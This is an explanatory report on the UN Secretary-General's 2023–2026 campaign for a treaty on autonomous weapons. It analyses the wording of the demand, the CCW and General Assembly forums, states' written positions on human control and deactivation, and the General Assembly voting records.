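# The United Nations campaign to prohibit autonomous weapons without human control, 2023–2026

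## What the Secretary-General asked for, and who can grant it

Once activated, an autonomous weapon system identifies, selects and engages targets without a human carrying out those steps. Such weapons are usually called lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) in UN documents and "killer robots" in newspapers. States have discussed them since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty whose parties meet in Geneva. In July 2023, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked states to agree by 2026 on a treaty that would prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest. Regional groups of states, the Red Cross and large majorities in the UN General Assembly have since supported this goal, but 2026 is ending without a treaty.

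### The wording of the demand

In *A New Agenda for Peace*, a policy brief that the UN published to prepare for a summit the following year, Guterres asked states to "conclude, by 2026, a legally binding instrument", meaning a treaty or protocol that binds the states that join it. Its first tier would prohibit lethal autonomous weapon systems that both "function without human control or oversight" and "cannot be used in compliance with international humanitarian law". Its second tier would "regulate all other types of autonomous weapons systems". International humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, requires armed forces, among other things, to distinguish civilians from fighters and to refrain from attacks that would do disproportionate harm to civilians.

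Which weapons the treaty would ban depends on how the second condition in that sentence is read. It may be a further test, so that the treaty would ban a weapon only if it lacks human control or oversight and also cannot be used lawfully. Or it may describe all weapons that lack human control or oversight. Guterres would then be giving a reason for banning all of them, which is that no army can use them lawfully.

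A hypothetical warship has a system that detects incoming missiles and shoots them down. Missiles arrive too fast for an officer to approve each shot, so the crew switches the system on and leaves it to select and engage targets unattended. The ship is far out at sea with no civilian traffic nearby, and the system fires only at objects flying towards the ship at missile speed. A navy could plausibly use it there without breaking humanitarian law. If the second condition is a further test, the system avoids the ban and falls in the second tier, where states would limit how and where navies may use it. If the condition is only a description, the treaty bans the system, at least in its unattended mode. The word "lethal" might still exempt it, since a missile has no crew. A drone that hunts for people in a crowded town, with no link to an operator and no means of telling fighters from civilians,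 would fall under the ban either way.

The narrow reading fits the grammar better. The two conditions modify the same noun and are joined by "and", and the phrase "all other types" allows for weapons that operate without human control but can still comply with the law. But the first tier would then cover only weapons that no force could lawfully use anyway. Such a ban could still be worth having, because it could cover building and selling these weapons as well as using them, and because states disagree about which weapons fail the legal test.

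The text around the recommendation supports the wider ban. The heading is "Prohibiting lethal autonomous weapons systems", and in the paragraph just above the recommendation Guterres called for a prohibition on machines that can take lives "without human involvement", with no mention of humanitarian law as a condition. In *Secretary-General's remarks at the launch of the Policy Brief*, he also left the condition out, saying the instrument was to prohibit systems "that function without human control". That omission proves little alone, because a speech covering a dozen sets of proposals has to shorten them, but he kept leaving the condition out in later years. On balance, the wording of the recommendation supports the narrow ban and Guterres's speeches support the wide one. A government that endorses "the Secretary-General's call" may mean either.

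### Control before and after activation

States disagree about whether a system is under "human control or oversight" if an officer sits at the ship's console and can switch it off. Much of the Geneva debate is about this question.

Before activating an autonomous weapon, a commander can control it by deciding what kinds of target it may attack, in what area and for how long, and should know from testing how it will behave. After activation, a person can watch the weapon, call off an attack or switch the weapon off. If control required a human to approve every target, all autonomous weapons would lack it by definition, and a two-tier treaty would ban them all, leaving none to regulate. Such a treaty therefore has to specify which of these other means count as control.

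The case for control after activation is that circumstances change. Laurent Gisel, who heads the arms unit of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), gave examples in UN Geneva's *Autonomous weapons controls*, a video report on an August 2026 press briefing. A fighter may surrender or be wounded, which makes attacking that person unlawful. Civilians may walk into the area, or the weapon may meet a situation nobody foresaw. An attack that was lawful at launch can therefore become unlawful minutes later. This argument is hard to apply to the ship's defences. An officer who must approve each interception may lose the ship, so nearly all the useful control lies in the switch and the settings the crew chose beforehand.

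Guterres and his officials have used different terms for the human role. The 2023 brief uses both "control or oversight" and "involvement", and in August 2026 a UN disarmament official spoke of "control and judgement". These terms set different standards. A soldier who sets a weapon's search area and walks away has been involved but, on most views, has not kept control. Human Rights Watch (2026) urged states to adopt the Geneva draft or a stronger text. It singled out a paragraph that breaks "human control and judgment" into components, including oversight by a "responsible chain of command" so that a human can assess whether an attack is legal.

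States have not settled the definition of the weapon either, as *‘Politically unacceptable, morally repugnant’* (2025), a UN News report reprinted by Global Issues, pointed out. In the same report, Nicole van Rooijen, who directs the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots, saw a consensus on a two-tier treaty. That consensus leaves open which weapons go in which tier. Gisel told the August briefing that weapons which select and engage targets without further human intervention "already exist".

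### Two forums and their rules

The Secretary-General has no vote on any of this. He can publish, report and urge, and states decide, chiefly in two places.

The General Assembly is one body that could act on the request. Every UN member has a vote there, and resolutions pass by a majority, or by two thirds of those voting on important questions. Its resolutions on disarmament are recommendations, so they place no legal duty on any state, however it voted. The majorities on autonomous weapons have been very large. In October 2026, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN chief urges ‘action’ to rein in ‘merciless’ autonomous weapons*, 163 states supported a resolution calling for negotiations and five opposed it. The Assembly can also open treaty negotiations itself, though the resulting treaty would bind only the states that chose to join.

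The other is the CCW, a framework treaty to which the parties add protocols on particular weapons. Over four decades, these have covered mines, incendiary weapons and explosive remnants of war. The treaty has 128 parties, according to Global Issues' *Guterres calls for a legally binding instrument for ‘killer robots'* (2026). A protocol on autonomous weapons would be the binding instrument that Guterres wants, but the parties decide by consensus, so a single objection stops a proposal. Tariq Rauf, a former official of the International Atomic Energy Agency, gave his personal view in Deen's *UN’s Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (2026), calling this a "single-party veto". The United States and Russia, which voted no in the Assembly in October, are both parties.

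The two bodies also involve different states. At least 96 took part in the informal consultations that the UN held in New York in May 2025, and Reaching Critical Will's *Informal consultations on autonomous weapon systems demonstrate wide support* (2025) describes these as partly a chance for governments without a seat in the Geneva expert talks to learn and engage. The argument for Geneva is that the countries that already have the technology are the reluctant ones, and a treaty that the willing majority wrote without them would not cover many of the armies it is meant to restrain. But a consensus rule lets those same countries decide how far the talks go. In Deen's report, Rauf judged that the states most committed to binding rules are increasingly prepared to pursue them outside the CCW if it stays blocked. An earlier group of states did this when they negotiated the ban on cluster munitions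 through the Oslo Process. Rauf thinks that whether states do so again depends on what CCW talks in 2027 and 2028 produce and on whether the pro-treaty majority has the political will to change venue.

By 2025, the diplomatic calendar matched Guterres's date. SIPRI (2025), the Stockholm peace research institute, called the end of 2026 "a critical juncture" because the mandate of the CCW's Group of Governmental Experts would expire as the parties met for a Review Conference, where they assess the whole convention.

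### From "ban" to "prohibitions and restrictions"

In 2019, well before the New Agenda, Guterres told the Geneva expert group that these weapons were "politically unacceptable" and morally repugnant (*Machines Capable of Taking Lives without Human Involvement Are Unacceptable*). He has used the same language ever since.

In October 2023, three months after the New Agenda, Guterres and Mirjana Spoljaric, the president of the ICRC, issued *Joint call by the United Nations Secretary-General*. It repeated the call for a prohibition on machines that take lives without human involvement, and described the autonomous targeting of humans as a moral line. But the specific ban they proposed used a test that is absent from the New Agenda. It would cover weapons that function "in such a way that their effects cannot be predicted", such as a weapon controlled by machine-learning software. For all other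 autonomous weapons, they asked for limits on where, when and for how long they are used, on the types of target and on the scale of force. They also asked for "effective human supervision, and timely intervention and deactivation".

That last phrase is the most explicit reference in any of the calls to stopping a weapon that is already running. It belongs to the second tier because the power to switch a weapon off is a condition on weapons that would remain legal. The ship's missile defence, which does one predictable thing, could stay in service under this appeal if someone were able to shut it down in time. Guterres and Spoljaric kept the deadline, asking for negotiations to end by 2026.

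The ICRC has since set out its own position more fully, and it is narrower than Guterres's strongest language. The ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) says, "The aim is not to ban all autonomous weapons". The organisation would prohibit weapons that carry an unacceptable risk of breaking humanitarian law, including unpredictable ones and any that target people directly. It would restrict the others by target, area, duration, situation and scale. The ICRC wants these rules in a new CCW protocol and cites Protocol IV, which prohibited blinding laser weapons before they were in wide use. Protocol IV is a fair precedent for timing but a weaker guide to whether states will agree, since armies are already using autonomous weapons, by the ICRC's own account, and have more to give up. Global Issues reported that Volker Türk, the UN human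 rights chief, asked in November 2026 for much the same two prohibitions, on weapons that target people and on weapons that their users cannot fully understand, predict, explain and control.

Guterres again called for a ban in a video message to states at the New York consultations in May 2025. He said in *Lethal Autonomous Weapon System ‘Politically Unacceptable, Morally Repugnant and Should Be Banned’* that machines able to take lives without human control "should be banned by international law", and he repeated the 2026 deadline. UN News described the message as a call for a "global ban". Spoljaric (2025) told the same meeting in *Preserving human control over the use of force* that the joint appeal with Guterres had been for "clear prohibitions and restrictions".

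In their renewed joint appeal of 25 August 2026, Guterres and Spoljaric used the milder phrase, asking for an instrument "to regulate autonomous weapon systems with clear prohibitions and restrictions". ABC News' *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules* noted that they had not asked for a blanket ban. They also no longer named a year for finishing a treaty. They wrote that negotiations "must begin now" and that the Review Conference in November offered the "clearest path available" for states to decide on them. At the briefing that day, Mélanie Régimbal, the head of the UN disarmament office in Geneva, restated the Secretary-General's older view that machines which kill without human control and judgement "should be prohibited under international law".

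Guterres scaled back his request again in a video message to the Review Conference on 16 November. Hürriyet Daily News quoted him asking the parties to "move towards negotiating" a binding instrument with "clear prohibitions and restrictions". In 2023 he had wanted a finished treaty by this point. The conference did not open treaty negotiations, and on 24 November he returned to the stronger wording in the Security Council. *U.N. urges responsible AI use and safeguards against autonomous weapons* (Deeb, 2026) reported that he called for urgent talks on an instrument to prohibit lethal autonomous weapons and declared that killer robots had no place in the future.

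The two phrasings are compatible, since a treaty of prohibitions and restrictions contains a ban on something, but the harsher one commits a listener to more. "Prohibitions or restrictions" is also part of the CCW's full title, so it is a natural phrase to use with that convention's parties. Audience cannot fully explain the choice, though, because the 2019 message, which used the harsher phrasing, went to the CCW's own experts. The milder phrasing is closer to what most governments say they want. *Lethal autonomous weapon systems*, a briefing paper for the Finnish Institute of International Affairs (Creutz, 2026), found that most states have called for regulation, while civil society organisations have pressed for a pre-emptive ban.

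Guterres will not be in office to pursue either version, because his term ends on 31 December 2026. In early December the Security Council had not agreed on a successor, according to Arab News' *UN still hasn't agreed on its next secretary-general* (2026). Rebeca Grynspan of Costa Rica led the tenth straw poll, according to leaked results in Xinhua's *UN Security Council holds 10th straw poll on secretary-general candidates* (2026), but two of the five permanent members opposed her.

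## What states declared and what they wrote to the Secretary-General

On 23 and 24 February 2023, five months before Guterres set his 2026 deadline, delegates from Latin American and Caribbean governments met in Costa Rica and called for a treaty in the Belén communiqué, which became a model for later declarations elsewhere. In 2024 the UN invited every state to send its views in writing. States endorsed a common goal in general terms in the declarations, but in their written replies they disagreed about what a treaty should ban, whether there should be one, and whether a human must be able to stop a weapon that is already operating.

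### Regional declarations

In the Belén communiqué, the delegates saw a need to work together towards "the urgent negotiation" of a binding treaty that would ban some forms of autonomy in weapons and limit others. They undertook to join the talks and seek common positions. They considered "meaningful human control" paramount for keeping individuals and states accountable and for preventing the further dehumanisation of war. They did not define that phrase, say which weapons to ban, set a date or choose between the CCW and other forums.

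Accounts differ on how many states backed the communiqué. Article 36's *Latin American and Caribbean states lead the way towards a treaty*, a commentary by an advocacy group, attributes it to 33 states, while Scoop's *NZ Killer Robots Campaign Welcomes Major Step Forward* reports 29 at the conference. The region has 33 independent states, so the larger figure probably comes from taking "Latin American and Caribbean States" to mean all of them. Costa Rica later sent the communiqué to the UN. The version in the United Nations' *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2024), the Secretary-General's report on the replies he received, has no list of signatories and is in the name of the "delegates". Article 36 valued the communiqué for giving the region a clear goal and for involving Caribbean states that do not belong to the CCW.

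A month later, the heads of state and government of 22 Ibero-American countries, including Spain and Portugal, repeated most of the wording at a summit in Santo Domingo. The Caribbean Community (CARICOM) followed with a declaration from a conference in Trinidad and Tobago. Stop Killer Robots, a partner in the event, reported in *Historic Declaration Adopted at CARICOM Conference* that the declaration stressed the risk of these weapons reaching criminals and terrorist groups. West African states met in Freetown in April 2024 and resolved to support "the urgent negotiation of a legally binding instrument". Sierra Leone, the host, sent the result to the UN as the "agreed position" of the regional bloc ECOWAS. The Freetown text is more tentative, because the states also pledged to keep working towards a common position.

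The Belén, Santo Domingo and Freetown texts all refer to meaningful human control, but none mentions switching a weapon off. Governments that want a human to supervise every attack could therefore support the same phrase as governments that would be satisfied with careful limits before launch.

### The Vienna conference

Austria tried to gather this support at a conference in Vienna on 29 and 30 April 2024. More than 1,000 people attended from 144 states, international organisations, industry, universities and civil society. The foreign ministers of Austria, Albania, Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Sierra Leone spoke (Human Rights Watch, 2024), and Pope Francis sent a message.

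The Austrian foreign minister, Alexander Schallenberg, presented the closing document as chair. Its points "represent exclusively the Conference Chair's Summary", and no delegation negotiated the wording. The Arms Control Association's *Strong Support at Conference for ‘Killer Robot’ Regulation* quotes Schallenberg's finding of a "strong convergence" on prohibiting systems that cannot comply with international law "or that are ethically unacceptable" and regulating the rest. The ethical test could prohibit a weapon that an army can use lawfully, such as one that accurately targets enemy soldiers. In the summary, Schallenberg singles out the targeting of people as a pressing ethical issue and warns that very fast weapons may leave no room for meaningful human control. The summary too omits any power to deactivate them.

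Austria invited other states to associate themselves with the summary. Twenty states, including Austria, had done so when the UN compiled its report. Stop Killer Robots later counted 32, fewer than a quarter of the states that sent representatives.

### How the UN collected the replies

On 1 February 2024, at the General Assembly's request, the UN disarmament office wrote to all member and observer states to ask how to address the challenges autonomous weapons raise and what role humans should have in the use of force. It also invited views from international organisations, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), civil society, scientists and industry. The Secretary-General's report, released in August, contains the replies received by 25 May: 43 from individual states, two from groups of states, one from the European Union, one from the ICRC and 28 from civil society. The two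 joint replies add 17 states that did not write individually, for a total of 60 states.

Other totals are higher because they include late replies or count differently. Stop Killer Robots' *Overview of submissions to the United Nations Secretary-General pursuant to Resolution 78/241* (2024) gives a total of 91 submissions, 58 of them from states, groups of states or international organisations. In *Guterres Calls for Autonomous Weapons Controls* (2024), Klare and Liang counted the views of 73 states and 33 civil society organisations.

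The Secretary-General's summary attributes most opinions to "several States" or "many States", so only the annexed replies show which states hold them. The UN asked an open question and sent no questionnaire, so a state that did not mention deactivation in its reply, for example, may have had no objection to it.

### Eight replies compared

The table shows eight of the replies in the United Nations report. Three come from treaty supporters and five from military powers that were more cautious or opposed.

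| State | Weapons it means | What to prohibit | Binding new rules? | Human intervention after activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Austria | Once activated, select targets and apply force without further human intervention | Weapons whose effects users cannot explain, predict or control; weapons that target people in violation of human dignity | Yes, by 2026 | Not mentioned; relies on understanding the weapon and limiting its use |
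| Mexico | Use AI to select and attack targets, with little or no human control | Among others, weapons that cannot distinguish civilians or have no means of cancelling an attack | Yes | Constant monitoring, with the possibility of stopping and deactivating the weapon |
| Pakistan | Select targets and apply force without human intervention after activation; capable of lethal force | Weapons outside human control and understanding, or unable to comply with humanitarian law | Yes, as a CCW protocol | A user must be able to intervene, interrupt and deactivate at all stages of use |
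| China | Wants states to agree a definition first and keep the word "lethal" | Only "unacceptable" systems | Worth considering for that class | Only a general call to keep AI "always under human control" |
| India | No definition; wants more work on one | No new ban; weapons that cannot comply with humanitarian law must not be used | Leaves the question open | Not mentioned; supports limits on targets, time, area and scale |
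| Israel | No definition; insists on "lethal" | Nothing beyond existing law | No | Not mentioned; denies that the law requires human control |
| Russia | Fully autonomous uncrewed weapons, except ammunition, with no operator involvement | Nothing new | No | An operator or higher-level system should be able to change the weapon's mode or deactivate it |
| United States | Includes missile defences and homing weapons that select and engage targets | Weapons that by nature cannot comply with humanitarian law | Sees existing law as the framework | "Appropriate" human judgement, at no fixed level |

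Whether the Patriot air-defence system counts as an autonomous weapon depends on the definition. The United States cited it as an example of weapons that select and engage targets and that states have used for decades "without legal controversy". Germany wrote that Patriot is merely "automatic", not autonomous, because its software follows fixed rules, whereas an autonomous weapon would calculate probabilities. The warship's missile defence from the earlier example would be a lawful autonomous weapon on the American view, but would probably fall outside a treaty on the German one.

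Germany reserved the term "lethal autonomous weapons systems" for machines that act outside human control, permit no further intervention and can set their own objectives. It wants a binding ban on these. Few armies would want a weapon that chooses its own mission, so such a ban would restrict them little. Austria would go much further, and Fiji and Malawi asked for a ban on all autonomous weapons that target people. Yet all four want to prohibit some weapons and regulate the others. The United States said that its proposal, drafted with six allies, also follows this "two-tier approach". But the draft articles list weapons that humanitarian law already forbids and measures for using the others lawfully, so a state's support for two tiers is weak evidence that it supports a new ban.

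China's position resembles the Secretary-General's but may be narrower. China said it would consider a treaty against "unacceptable" weapons, following the example of the protocol on blinding lasers, and mentioned five characteristics of such weapons that it had proposed in a 2022 working paper for the Geneva group. They include full autonomy, the ability to evolve through learning and the impossibility of terminating the weapon once it has started. If the ban covered only weapons with all five, it would exclude almost any design with an off switch.

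Treaty supporters also disagreed about where to negotiate. Pakistan, Germany and the Philippines preferred the CCW, while Fiji wanted the General Assembly because it could "aim higher, move faster" and include everyone. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2024) likewise called for a new forum to meet the 2026 deadline. Sweden replied that the problem was some states' lack of political will, not the Geneva format, and that a parallel process would not solve it. Russia opposed moving the subject to any other platform, "including the United Nations".

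### The power to stop a running weapon

A state's view on deactivation does not reliably indicate its view on a treaty. Russia saw no convincing grounds for any new restriction, yet it asked for a control loop through which an operator can partially or completely deactivate the weapon. It also wanted operators to monitor these weapons continuously and be able to terminate a mission in an emergency. Austria, the treaty's leading advocate, did not mention such a power. It wanted to secure control through the user's understanding of the weapon and its surroundings, and limits on time, area, types of target and number of engagements.

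Russia's statement, however, would allow "an upper-level control system", which could be another machine, to intervene in place of a person, and would let each state choose its own forms of control. Mexico would ban any weapon that has no mechanism to cancel or suspend an attack when the target turns out to be civilian or specially protected. Those who carry out attacks already have a similar duty to stop such attacks under Article 57 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. Mexico's proposal would oblige designers to make that duty possible to fulfil.

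Several other states also wanted humans to be able to deactivate these weapons. Ireland wanted humans to be able to "intervene, interrupt and deactivate" throughout a weapon's life. Luxembourg referred to a "kill switch" for cases in which a system acts against its operator's will. Italy wanted to make deactivation and fail-safe mechanisms mandatory. A group of mostly Latin American states had drafted a CCW protocol with measures to ensure "effective human oversight, intervention and deactivation".

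A human can switch off a weapon remotely only if a signal reaches it, but an enemy may jam the link, and an underwater drone may have none. Finland wrote that meaningful involvement "does not always require constant human-machine connection", provided that other measures ensure compliance with the law. A rule requiring permanent human access would therefore exclude some weapons that Finland's rule would permit. Germany and Japan listed self-deactivation among the possible safeguards, for instance when a weapon's set time runs out. This protects people outside the planned area or period, but not a soldier who surrenders within them, unless the weapon can recognise the surrender.

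### Whether existing law is enough

The United Kingdom made the fullest case against a new treaty. It argued that humanitarian law applies to every weapon whatever its technology, that Article 36 of Additional Protocol I obliges states to check whether a new weapon would be illegal, and that responsibility remains with states and commanders because nobody can transfer it to a machine. It therefore saw "no gap" for a treaty to fill, and suggested that the Geneva group write an authoritative statement of how the law applies, together with best practice.

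Opponents of new rules added that autonomy can protect civilians. If so, a broad ban could lead to more civilian deaths. The United States argued that weapons with "smart" features are more precise than weapons without them. Russia wrote that autonomous weapons avoid mistakes caused by an operator's mental or physical state, or by the operator's "moral, religious or ethical beliefs". India and Israel also expected the technology to help armies comply with the law.

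The replies contain no data to support this claimed benefit. It is plausible for a homing missile, which is more likely than an unguided shell to hit the tank it was fired at. But choosing the right target is a different task from hitting it. New Zealand, like Gisel, had in mind the fighter who suddenly becomes a protected person. It also doubted that anyone could reduce proportionality judgements, which weigh expected civilian harm against military advantage, to easily coded instructions.

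The dispute over accountability is fairly narrow, since neither side thinks a machine can be held responsible. Treaty supporters worry about cases in which a commander could not have foreseen what the weapon did. Moldova feared that such cases would shield commanders from war-crimes charges. Austria would require whoever authorises force to be able to predict and explain its effects. Britain also expects its personnel to understand a weapon's likely effect, but considers existing law sufficient to ensure this.

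Weapon reviews are the weakest part of the case for relying on existing law. New Zealand and Russia both said that Article 36 sets no common method and does not require states to publish the results. Other governments thus have little means of checking whether a state has tested an unpredictable weapon properly. New Zealand saw these gaps as a reason to add specific rules, while Russia concluded that a universal procedure would be futile.

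Israel and Sri Lanka both wrote that existing humanitarian law contains no specific requirement of human control, but they drew opposite conclusions. Israel objected to treating control as a rule because it considered control only one possible way of fulfilling other duties. Sri Lanka wanted a treaty to add such a requirement. The Harvard Law School Human Rights Clinic's *Regional Solidarity Crucial in Future Treaty Negotiations* similarly argues that the law needs an update because its drafters had humans in mind. Pakistan argued from precedent that if it were enough to say that humanitarian law applies to all weapons, states would not have needed the existing CCW protocols.

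The ethical objection, that it is wrong for a machine to decide to kill a person, applies however well the weapon works. Egypt wrote that even if an algorithm could determine what is legal, it could never determine what is ethical. Sri Lanka and others invoked the Martens clause, a provision of humanitarian treaties that appeals to "principles of humanity" and the "dictates of public conscience" where no specific rule applies. Russia answered that such principles cannot be the sole ground for restricting a weapon. The ethical objection hardly applies to a system that shoots down missiles, so it is a stronger argument for banning autonomous weapons that target people than for banning all autonomous weapons.

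### Silent states and cheap promises

The replies are good evidence of what the governments that wrote them wanted to be seen supporting, and why. They are much weaker evidence of other governments' positions. Even by Klare and Liang's count, about 120 states expressed no view in the report, though many of these had endorsed a regional declaration. No CARICOM member replied in time, and Sierra Leone and Nigeria were the only ECOWAS members that did. Fiji cited 109 states in favour of a binding instrument, so dozens of them must have declared their support elsewhere.

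Some governments were also more guarded in their own statements than in joint ones. Spain was among the countries at the Ibero-American summit that called for urgent treaty negotiations, but its own reply endorsed two tiers without asking for a treaty. Argentina also attended the summit and had helped to draft the proposed CCW protocol. In 2024 it asked for non-binding instruments as well, and insisted that no measure should limit a state's right to develop or use autonomous technologies. The protocol's backers described themselves as a group of 16 in a joint reply to the UN, but the reply lists only 14 names, omitting Argentina and Uruguay.

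Many supporters of a treaty would give up little by joining it. Costa Rica has no army, and Kiribati noted that its region is not a major producer of these weapons. Britain and Japan also give up little by assuring others that they will not develop weapons without human involvement, since both want to keep using autonomy with some human involvement. Pakistan has a large army and would give up more under its own proposal, which would confine autonomous weapons to military objects, away from concentrations of civilians, with a human able to deactivate them. But the same treaty would restrain India if India joined, so Pakistan might gain more security than it gave up.

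## How states voted in the General Assembly

Nearly all governments have voted on autonomous weapons, though most never wrote to the Secretary-General about them. Only nine of the UN's 193 members took no part in the General Assembly's December 2024 vote. A vote reveals less about a government's position than a written reply does, because the government can only vote yes, vote no or abstain on a text drafted mostly by others.

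### Four resolutions in four years

The Assembly's involvement began in October 2022, when 70 states, just over a third of the UN's membership, delivered a joint statement on autonomous weapons. It was the largest cross-regional statement in UN discussions of the issue up to then, according to Stop Killer Robots' *70 states deliver joint statement on autonomous weapons systems*.

In 2023 Austria, with 42 co-sponsors, proposed the General Assembly's first resolution on autonomous weapons in its disarmament committee, the First Committee. The full Assembly adopted it on 22 December as resolution 78/241. The Convention on Cluster Munitions' *First Committee Report 2023* (2023) reprints a UN summary of the draft, in which states expressed concern about an arms race, a lower threshold for conflict and the spread of these weapons to armed groups, and stressed an "urgent need" to respond. The Assembly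 asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views, which he published in his 2024 report.

In September 2024, world leaders adopted the Pact for the Future at the summit for which Guterres had written his New Agenda for Peace. They adopted it without a vote, so the wording had to be acceptable to governments that oppose a treaty. The leaders agreed to urgently advance talks on autonomous weapons in the existing intergovernmental process, with a view to developing an "instrument", which could be either a treaty or a political declaration. The Pact includes neither the ban Guterres had called for nor his 2026 deadline.

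In resolution 79/62, adopted that December, the Assembly created a second forum for discussing autonomous weapons. *UN Moves to Expand Autonomous Weapons Discussions* (Klare, 2024) reported that the resolution mandated informal consultations in New York in 2025, where governments and non-governmental organisations would consider the weapons' dangers and possible controls. These were the first talks on the subject open to all states, according to Stop Killer Robots' *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* (2024). Ninety-six states attended in May 2025, so at least 70 of the resolution's 166 supporters did not. Attending takes more effort than voting, but absence need not mean indifference, because small missions have many meetings to cover.

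In resolution 80/57, of 1 December 2025, the Assembly encouraged "further exchanges" but did not order another round of talks. The main operative paragraph calls on the parties to the CCW, which meet in Geneva, to work towards completing their "set of elements for an instrument", the draft known as the rolling text, "with a view to future negotiations". Guterres's call to begin negotiating a binding treaty appears only in the preamble. The Assembly "noted" the call, which in UN drafting means recording a position without endorsing it. The same paragraph cites his remark that the CCW's work was moving in the right direction. Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025) called the result "extremely disappointing" because, in the campaign's view, most states wanted to launch negotiations urgently.

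The First Committee approved a fourth resolution in October 2026, again by a very large majority, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. Hürriyet Daily News reported that the text called for negotiations, which could mean a demand to start them or something closer to the 2025 wording about negotiating in future. By 5 December, news outlets had not reported a vote in the full Assembly, which had voted on the previous two resolutions on 2 December 2024 and 1 December 2025.

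### What the totals measure

Each result below gives the votes for, the votes against and the abstentions, in that order.

| Resolution | First Committee | Full Assembly | Yes as share of yes and no votes | Yes as share of all 193 members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 78/241 (2023) | 164–5–8 | 152–4–11 | 97.4% | 78.8% |
| 79/62 (2024) | 161–3–13 | 166–3–15 | 98.2% | 86.0% |
| 80/57 (2025) | 156–5–8 | 164–6–7 | 96.5% | 85.0% |
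| 2026 draft | 163 for, 5 against | No vote reported by 5 December | 97.0% (committee) | 84.5% (committee) |

The Assembly's rules treat states that abstain as not voting, so the share of votes in favour is the number of yes votes divided by the total of yes and no votes. For resolution 80/57, that is 164 out of 170, or 96.5 per cent. By this measure, support was highest in 2024. If abstentions are included in the denominator, the shares are 91.0 per cent in 2023, 90.2 per cent in 2024 and 92.7 per cent in 2025, and 2024 becomes the lowest because 15 states abstained. The share varied little from year to year by either measure.

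The rise in yes votes from 152 in December 2023 to 166 a year later, which some campaigners cite as growing support for a treaty, mostly reflects attendance. In November 2023, 164 states had already voted yes in committee, but 26 members took no part in the full Assembly's vote that December, three days before Christmas. In 2024, the count instead rose between the two votes, from 161 in committee to 166 in the Assembly. Botswana, the Central African Republic, Congo, Eswatini and Grenada accounted for that rise, according to *166 States Vote to Adopt Lethal Autonomous Weapons Resolution at the UNGA*, a note on the Effective Altruism Forum.

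### Five military powers

Stable totals can hide governments that change sides. The votes of five countries in the full Assembly show how much movement there was.

| State | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Yes | Yes | No |
| Russia | No | No | No |
| India | No | Abstained | Yes or did not vote |
| China | Abstained | Abstained | Abstained |
| Israel | Abstained | Abstained | No |

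Russia has been the most consistent opponent. Before the committee vote in 2023, its delegate said it opposed any binding instrument and any moratorium on developing or using the weapons. He also objected that the draft dwelt on their risks and ignored their usefulness in defence, counter-terrorism and mine clearance. The UN General Assembly's *First Committee 28th meeting* (2023) is the verbatim record of the speech.

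The American switch from yes to no is harder to explain from the texts alone. In 2023 the United States was "pleased to support" the resolution but warned against creating a parallel process outside the CCW. By 2025 the sponsors had dropped the New York consultations and were asking the CCW to finish its own work. This was much closer to what the United States had wanted, yet it voted no. It may have objected to the reference to future negotiations. But that autumn it also switched from yes to no on a separate resolution about military uses of AI, which did little more than arrange three days of talks. Klare (2025), in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, quoted the American delegation's objection that this could lead to "a global governance regime" with centralised control over a critical technology. He found the objection consistent with President Trump's aim of American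 dominance in AI. The two switches suggest that a change of policy in Washington mattered more than any wording about autonomous weapons. The United States voted no again in October 2026.

Israel, which had abstained, began voting no in the same year as the United States. India moved the other way. It opposed the first resolution and abstained on the second, and United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025) does not list it among the opponents or abstainers on the third. India may have missed that vote, but it more likely voted yes, since it had explained its position in committee a month earlier. China's three abstentions fit the conditional interest in a treaty that it had expressed in its written reply.

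Six of the 15 states that abstained in 2024 are on or near Russia's western border: Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland, Romania and Ukraine, according to the University of Padova Human Rights Centre. Governments that may need such weapons against a larger army have an obvious reason for caution. Only Poland abstained again in 2025. The end of the New York talks may have reassured the other five, although the vote totals don't show why they stopped abstaining. Eight of the 15 neither abstained nor voted no in 2025. The sponsors thus gained ground among hesitant states, but they lost the support of the United States.

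### Why a yes is not a vote for a ban

On 1 November 2023, Egypt and the United States both voted for the draft resolution on autonomous weapons. Egypt's delegate said that an algorithm must not be in full control of decisions to kill or harm people. The American delegate said that "the time is not right to begin negotiating a legally binding instrument". Both could vote for the draft because it asked for a report, and the United States hoped the report would help the expert group in Geneva.

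Resolution 80/57 calls on states to do more, but it still prohibits nothing. Under its strongest sentence, any weapon that cannot be used in compliance with humanitarian law "must not be used", a rule that governments opposed to a treaty already accept. On the human role, the Assembly stressed only "the importance of the role of humans in the use of force". The resolution does not use the words "human control" or mention any power to intervene in an attack or deactivate a weapon, so a government could support all of it and still field a weapon that nobody can recall after launch.

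Those sentences were so uncontroversial that no state asked for a separate vote on them. States asked for separate votes on 11 other paragraphs, and Reaching Critical Will's *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2025* (2025) gives the results. The full Assembly passed the paragraph on future negotiations by 138 to 5 and the one noting Guterres's call by 140 to 3, with 14 abstentions each time. Four states voted against putting the subject on the next year's agenda.

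The whole resolution received 164 yes votes, while the paragraph on negotiations received 138. Most of the difference is again due to attendance, since 20 fewer states took part in the separate vote on the paragraph. Nineteen states voted no or abstained on the paragraph, compared with 13 on the whole resolution, so at least six states must have voted for the resolution without supporting its reference to negotiations. A very large majority was still willing to see negotiations at some point, although the paragraph does not commit states to a date, a ban or a legally binding result.

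The same day, the Assembly voted on a resolution about AI in the command systems of nuclear weapons. In this text, states did demand that "human control and oversight is maintained" over those systems until nuclear weapons are eliminated. It passed with much lower support, by 118 to 9 with 44 abstentions, and France and the United Kingdom joined Russia and the United States in voting no. Disputes over nuclear disarmament probably explain much of the difference, so the vote is a poor predictor of support for a treaty on autonomous weapons. It does show that resolutions on AI and weapons do not always win more than 160 votes.

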